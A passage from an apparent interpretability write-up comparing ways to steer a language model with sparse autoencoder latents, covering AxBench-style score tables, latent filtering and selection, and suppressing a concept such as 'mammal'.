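| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Latents, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
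| Latents, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered latents scored about three times as high as the latents in the original AxBench result. The unfiltered latents also scored higher than before, so part of this improvement came from other differences between the experiments. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked far better than steering with any latent, so steering makes most sense where prompting is unsuitable. Latents can also get a high output score by producing particular words. A latent could pass the filter by making the model write "mammal" more often, without changing what the model infers about whales.

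*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that no selection method it tested steadily improved steering as the number of latents grew, because weak or harmful latents eventually outweighed the useful ones. It is therefore safer to test each latent's effect separately and stop adding latents when the results no longer improve.

For steering a broad concept, a small group of latents can still be better than one narrow latent. In the combined dictionary of the four-direction example, only half of the dog latent's squared length lies along *mammal*, compared with 75% for the sum of the dog, cat and whale latents. The mammal latent is a poor detector, but it is even better than the group for steering because its decoder direction is exactly *mammal*.

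Suppressing the concept is harder. On dog text, turning off the mammal latent does nothing because it is already inactive, and turning off the dog latent removes *dog* as well as *mammal*. Removing the probe's direction from the activations avoids both problems if that direction represents *mammal* itself. The probe will then score zero whether or not the model still uses the category, so a researcher has to check the model's answers about several mammals.
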